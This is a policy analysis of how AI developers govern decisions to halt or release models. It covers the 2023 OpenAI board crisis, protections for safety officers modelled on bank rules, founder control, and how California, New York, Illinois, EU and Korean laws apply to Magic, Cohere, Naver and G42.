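The board had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave hardly any further explanation. It also removed Brockman as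 chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did. Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. The directors instead replaced their first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. Microsoft then announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group.

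By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat.

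Nobody successfully challenged the board's right to dismiss Altman. The directors gave way because the staff could have left almost at once for Microsoft, which had the money and computing power to employ them, leaving the board little to govern. Many employees were probably loyal to Altman or angry at the lack of an explanation, but they also had money at stake. The crisis had put in doubt a planned share sale, at a valuation of about $86 billion, that would have let them cash in part of their holdings.

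The directors also had the information problem that Aghion and Tirole describe. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so it couldn't know how well they worked. Altman's supporters dispute her account of his conduct. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI's summary of the firm's findings attributes the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

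This makes the episode weak evidence about a safety halt. The board removed the staff's leader without telling them why, rather than asking them to delay a particular model because of a test result. A board that postponed a launch by a month and showed employees the reason would be asking much less of them and might keep their support.

OpenAI's structure was also unusual because its board did not answer to shareholders. At an ordinary company it would, so a board that dismisses a chief executive usually has the main investors' support or at least knows where they stand. That would have made Altman's removal easier to sustain, but it might also have kept the board from attempting it. At Aleph Alpha, by contrast, a large investor gained influence and the founder, Andrulis, lost his job. Neither case is a reliable guide to what would happen at the four companies.

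Still, each of them has a partner that could do what Microsoft did. Schwarz will provide Cohere with money and cloud services, and Naver depends on Nvidia for its planned data centres. The directors of either company would be wise to find out what their partner thinks before confronting the chief executive. A mass resignation seems more dangerous for Magic or Cohere, whose value lies largely in a small number of researchers, than for Naver, which had 5,130 employees in June 2026 and earns money from search and shopping. G42's chairman is so powerful that it is hard to imagine the other directors revolting against him.

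### Who could dismiss the person who says no?

Banks have dealt with this problem for longer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, recommends in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) that the board or its risk committee approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer. A chief executive who wanted to remove the officer would therefore have to persuade the directors first. The bank should also disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

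Cohere's framework gives its Chief Scientist no comparable protection, and Gomez presumably appoints and dismisses the Chief Scientist. A famous scientist has some informal protection, since Gomez might fear that dismissing them would lead colleagues to leave too. A less well-known successor would lack that protection and so have much less real authority in the same post.

The merger may add to the confusion about who has this authority now. ITPro reports that Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of Aleph Alpha, will become Cohere's chief research officer when the deal closes. His claim to the Chief Scientist's old power over releases would then be about as plausible as Joelle Pineau's or Phil Blunsom's. If the three disagreed about a launch, Gomez could settle it by saying which of them had inherited that power.

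Naver's directors are harder to remove. Shareholders elect them, and South Korean company law requires two thirds of the votes cast at a shareholder meeting to dismiss one early. Neither Lee nor the pension fund could come close to that alone. But a board normally chooses its own committee members, so a director who annoyed the chairman would be more likely to lose a place on the risk management committee, or a nomination for another term, than to be dismissed. Protection from dismissal also helps only if the directors hear about the problem.

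At Naver, Yoo Bong-seok would probably be the person to tell them. Naver appointed him chief responsibility officer from February 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *네이버, C레벨 리더 3명 추가 선임…그룹 역량 통합·시너지 확대*, and his office apparently contains the AI Safety Center. A former newspaper journalist, he joined Naver in 2007, ran its news and media services, and later led policy and risk management. After so long at the company, he must know whom to call when something goes wrong. But he would have to rely on the centre's technical judgement, and Naver hasn't published any rule that would stop the chief executive from replacing him after an unwelcome call.

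G42's safety officers are in a similar position. Peng Xiao gives the Responsible AI Executive Council its authority, so he could presumably change its members. He also sits on the board of directors. G42's policy against retaliation may protect an employee who reports a concern, but it's less likely to help an officer if Xiao moves them to another job and calls it a reorganisation. Edelman is better placed because he is a director as well as an executive, but he too would need Tahnoon's continued support.

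At Magic, a staff member reports to the board every quarter, which helps somewhat because an attentive director would ask why if that person stopped appearing. However, Magic doesn't say who appoints this person or who can dismiss them. If the founders hold those powers, the person may gradually soften the reports without being told to.

Whistleblower law may help some of these people, but it generally covers retaliation for reporting a problem and doesn't give anyone the power to delay a launch. The four companies could adopt the banks' rule on their own at almost no cost. They would only need to promise that nobody will remove or reassign the safety officer without the board's approval, and that the directors will speak to the officer alone before they vote.

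### Wouldn't a committed founder be quicker?

There is a good argument that concern about founders is misplaced. A founder who takes the danger seriously can stop a launch with one phone call. A committee has to arrange a meeting, read the papers and agree on what the test showed, and its members may each hope that somebody else will object first. The founder also has less reason than a hired executive to fear dismissal, and can tell disappointed investors to wait.

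Staff may also accept a halt more readily from a founder than from a board. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, most employees sided with him. Far fewer would probably have threatened to leave if Altman had announced that he was postponing a model because it frightened him. Meta's founder controls a majority of the votes, and the company delayed its Muse model despite weak written rules.

A board or a safety officer matters when the founder wants to launch a model and shouldn't. The founder's speed, confidence and influence over staff then make the launch harder to prevent. Founder control does allow faster decisions, and it may work better for most decisions at a company of Magic's size. The founder could also keep the power to stop a model, since nobody was proposing to take it away.

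Commitment can also fade under pressure. A founder may sincerely promise in 2024 to halt development, and in 2026 have two months of money left and an investor who will pay only after the next release. If a test for biological weapons risk then gave an ambiguous result, the founder might accept the reassuring interpretation a little more readily than in 2024, even while still taking the risk seriously.

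A company could keep the advantage of speed by making a launch easier to stop than to restart. The founder, the safety officer or the board could each halt a launch alone, but at least two of them would have to agree to resume it. A nervous officer would sometimes delay a harmless product, so the officer's halt might expire after a few weeks unless the board extended it. In the biological-weapons case, the founder could still stop the launch that afternoon, and the officer could stop it if the founder didn't.

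## Does any law supply a check that the frameworks lack?

Several laws provide an outside check on the largest developers. California can fine them for breaking their own safety frameworks, Illinois will require them to hire independent auditors from 2028, and the European Commission can have a model taken off the market. It's unclear whether any of the four companies trains models large enough to fall under these rules.

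Most of the laws measure size by the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. The American states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union (EU) set it at 10^25, a tenth of that.

### California makes a framework enforceable

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of the state's law, which took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has to do much more.

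SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and internal governance. But the company doesn't have to name a decision-maker, give its board a vote or hire an outside tester. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Seoul commitments have much the same weakness.

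Under a new penalty, the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework for up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut that maximum from $10 million, and it is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. A fine of that size wouldn't deter a company that expected to earn $200 million from launching on time, though the company might worry about what a lawsuit would reveal.

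The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. If SB 53 applied to G42 and the company broke its own rule that development "must be paused", the attorney general would have a fairly clear case. Cohere's rule of "no significant regressions" would lead to an argument about the word "significant", so a cautious lawyer would advise a client to use wording like Cohere's.

A company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so it could apparently weaken a rule the week before a launch and explain the change afterwards. The text doesn't require approval or a waiting period, though the attorney general might find some other ground to object.

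SB 53's disclosure rule would make more difference in the hypothetical biological-weapons case. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement by the day it launches a model. Management could still launch on schedule, but it would have to disclose the alarming result or risk a penalty for hiding it. The developer may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why.

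The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A company therefore couldn't dismiss a danger because a competitor's model gives the same help, which some of the leading developers' frameworks allow companies to do.

Nobody can order a halt under SB 53. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and would have let the attorney general seek a court order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

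### Protection for staff who report a danger

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues.

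This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator would probably qualify, but an engineer who happened to see the test result might not. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, which matters because companies often hire outsiders to try to break their models.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused in them. This would fix a problem at Naver and G42, where executives can decide which concerns to escalate. But if an employee complains two weeks before a launch, the quarterly meeting could easily come after it.

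An employee at a company below the computing threshold would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to the committee's analysis, that law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of law. Magic might not break any law by ignoring its promise to halt development, so an engineer who reported this could have less protection than one who reported the same conduct at OpenAI.

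### New York's filing rule and Illinois's auditors

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same two thresholds as SB 53 and requires nearly the same framework, though the company must describe its methods "in detail". Fines for large developers go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no audit requirement or whistleblower section of its own.

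The original bill was much stronger. It would have prohibited the release of a model that its own developer determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final text has no such ban. The original maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

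The final act does bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The company meets this condition by filing paperwork and paying a fee, however dangerous the model is. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, so if Magic, Cohere or G42 ever met the thresholds, New York's regulators would learn who its main owners are, though not necessarily who controls the votes.

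Illinois went further on outside review. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A large frontier developer must have an independent third party audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The penalties match New York's, and private citizens can't sue under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the act also protects whistleblowers and creates confidential reporting channels.

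A late draft of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes the audit legislators wanted, although the enacted details may differ. Neither the auditor nor the company could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on its findings. The auditor would see unredacted documents and assess whether the company had appointed senior staff to implement the rules and given them enough power. The company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

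That assessment of senior staff is close to what the four frameworks need. An auditor at Cohere, for example, would have to ask who holds the Chief Scientist's authority over releases. But the auditor would report once a year and couldn't block a launch.

California also considered requiring audits. *SB 53*, an earlier analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a plan to start them in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later dropped the requirement. Illinois will start its audits two years earlier than California had planned, so its first auditors may not have much experience.

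### The European Commission can withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on evidence such as its capabilities, training data or number of business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such a model.

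Developers of these models must run evaluations, including adversarial tests, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The rules also apply to foreign companies that put such a model on the European market. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the act's general rules, but not from the ones on systemic risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, appoint independent experts to examine a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Naver, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $250 million.

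This is the clearest outside power over a release in any of the laws covered here. But the Commission regulates access to the European market, so it has no comparable power to stop a training run. It would also need to know about the danger, and a recall can't retrieve downloaded copies of a model such as Command A+.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, they should assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. This is fairly similar to the structure Campos and colleagues propose. Under the code, companies should go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and should give qualified independent evaluators access to the model. They may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar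 to one already shown to be safe, or if they tried and failed to find a suitable evaluator.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Magic, Naver and G42 weren't on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. The code's safety chapter would require Cohere to name the people responsible for risk much more clearly than its own framework does, but the chapter applies only if Cohere has a model with systemic risk.

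A rough calculation suggests that this is possible. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Command A has 111 billion parameters, so it would pass 10^25 operations after about 15 trillion tokens, which is a plausible amount for a large model of 2025. It would need about 150 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold, which is very unlikely. Cohere doesn't appear to have published how many tokens Command A was trained on, or enough information to repeat the calculation for Command A+. Since Command A was released before August 2025, Cohere would in any case have until August 2027 to make it comply with the act.

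### Korea and the United Arab Emirates

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Under its implementing decree, the Act's safety duties apply to systems that reach 10^26 operations and meet further conditions on how advanced and how risky they are. A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to manage safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

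The act doesn't require board approval or outside testing before a company releases a model. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

Naver may well be below the computing threshold, but some of its services could still fall under the act's separate rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. These rules require risk management and human oversight whatever the model's size. But they don't restore the instruction to withhold a dangerous release, which Naver dropped in 2026.

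The United Arab Emirates doesn't appear to have a comparable binding law on severe risks from AI models. It has published principles, including a 2024 charter on developing and using AI, but these don't give an independent regulator the power to stop a release. G42's agreements with Microsoft and the US government may restrict the company more.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Internal responsibility | Outside assessment | Power to halt |
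|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Describe governance; share staff reports with directors quarterly | Describe how the company uses third parties | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Describe governance in detail | Describe how the company uses third parties | Only a ban on operating without a filed statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | In the late draft, auditors assess senior staff's powers | Annual independent audit from 2028 | In the late draft, only a ban on operating without a filed statement |
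| EU, AI Act and code | Above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | The code asks for assigned responsibilities | The code asks for independent evaluators, with exceptions | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Above 10^26 operations, with further conditions | Set up a risk management system | Submit results to the ministry | The minister can order a company to stop a violation |

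### Do the four companies qualify?

Being foreign doesn't exempt a company from the American laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. The firm notes that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations so far, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

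| Company | Revenue above $500 million? | Computing power of its largest training run | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Unknown | Unknown | Probably outside the American large-developer rules; EU status unclear |
| Cohere | Unknown | Unknown | Probably outside the American rules; possibly within the EU's |
| Naver | Yes, about $8 billion in 2025 | Unknown | Would have the full American duties if it passed 10^26 operations |
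| G42 | Unknown; its affiliates' revenue counts too | Unknown | Depends mainly on computing power |

In California, a company that passed the computing threshold but not the revenue one would have to publish a short report with each model, report critical incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but it wouldn't need a framework. These lighter duties would be harder to enforce because the civil penalty for breaking the transparency rules applies only to large developers.

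California's law counts the computing power used in both the original training run and later modifications, so it is also unclear whether a company that slightly retrains someone else's very large open model becomes a frontier developer itself. A company the size of Magic may be more likely to cross the threshold this way than by training such a model from scratch.

### Why legislators left smaller developers out

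California's legislators wanted to warn the public about the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". According to the committee's analysis, the stricter duties should fall on better-resourced developers. To reduce opposition, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the computing threshold from the bill.

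This is sensible as far as paperwork goes. A computing threshold is also easy to apply, because a company can usually tell before training whether the law will cover it.

But revenue has little to do with danger. A startup with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales could train a very capable model and avoid the framework requirement. Computing power is a better measure, though it becomes a less reliable one as training gets more efficient. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that "smaller, specialized models" might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

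In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

For now, the law provides the weakest check on the companies with the weakest frameworks. California can sue OpenAI for breaking its published rules, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to enforce the framework of a company below the threshold, even though that framework may be the only document that addresses the danger. Such a company can also delete its framework without telling a regulator.

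General law fills a little of this gap. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices whatever the company's size, and it has long pursued companies that broke their own privacy promises. It might apply the same reasoning to a safety framework, particularly if customers had relied on it. But the agency would need a clear promise and evidence that the company broke it. Magic's commitment to halt development is clear enough, but the benchmark scores that would show a breach are private. Naver's current framework contains almost no enforceable promise about halting.

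Legislators could close more of the gap with little added burden by making the first stage of METR's template compulsory above a much lower computing threshold and requiring developers to send the test results to a regulator.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the main proposal in Congress on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to write risk plans, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. As introduced in July, the bill would also have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in these areas.

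Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting more protective state laws survive. That could keep Illinois's audits in place, depending on the final wording. It wouldn't help with smaller developers, because the bill as introduced covers only companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
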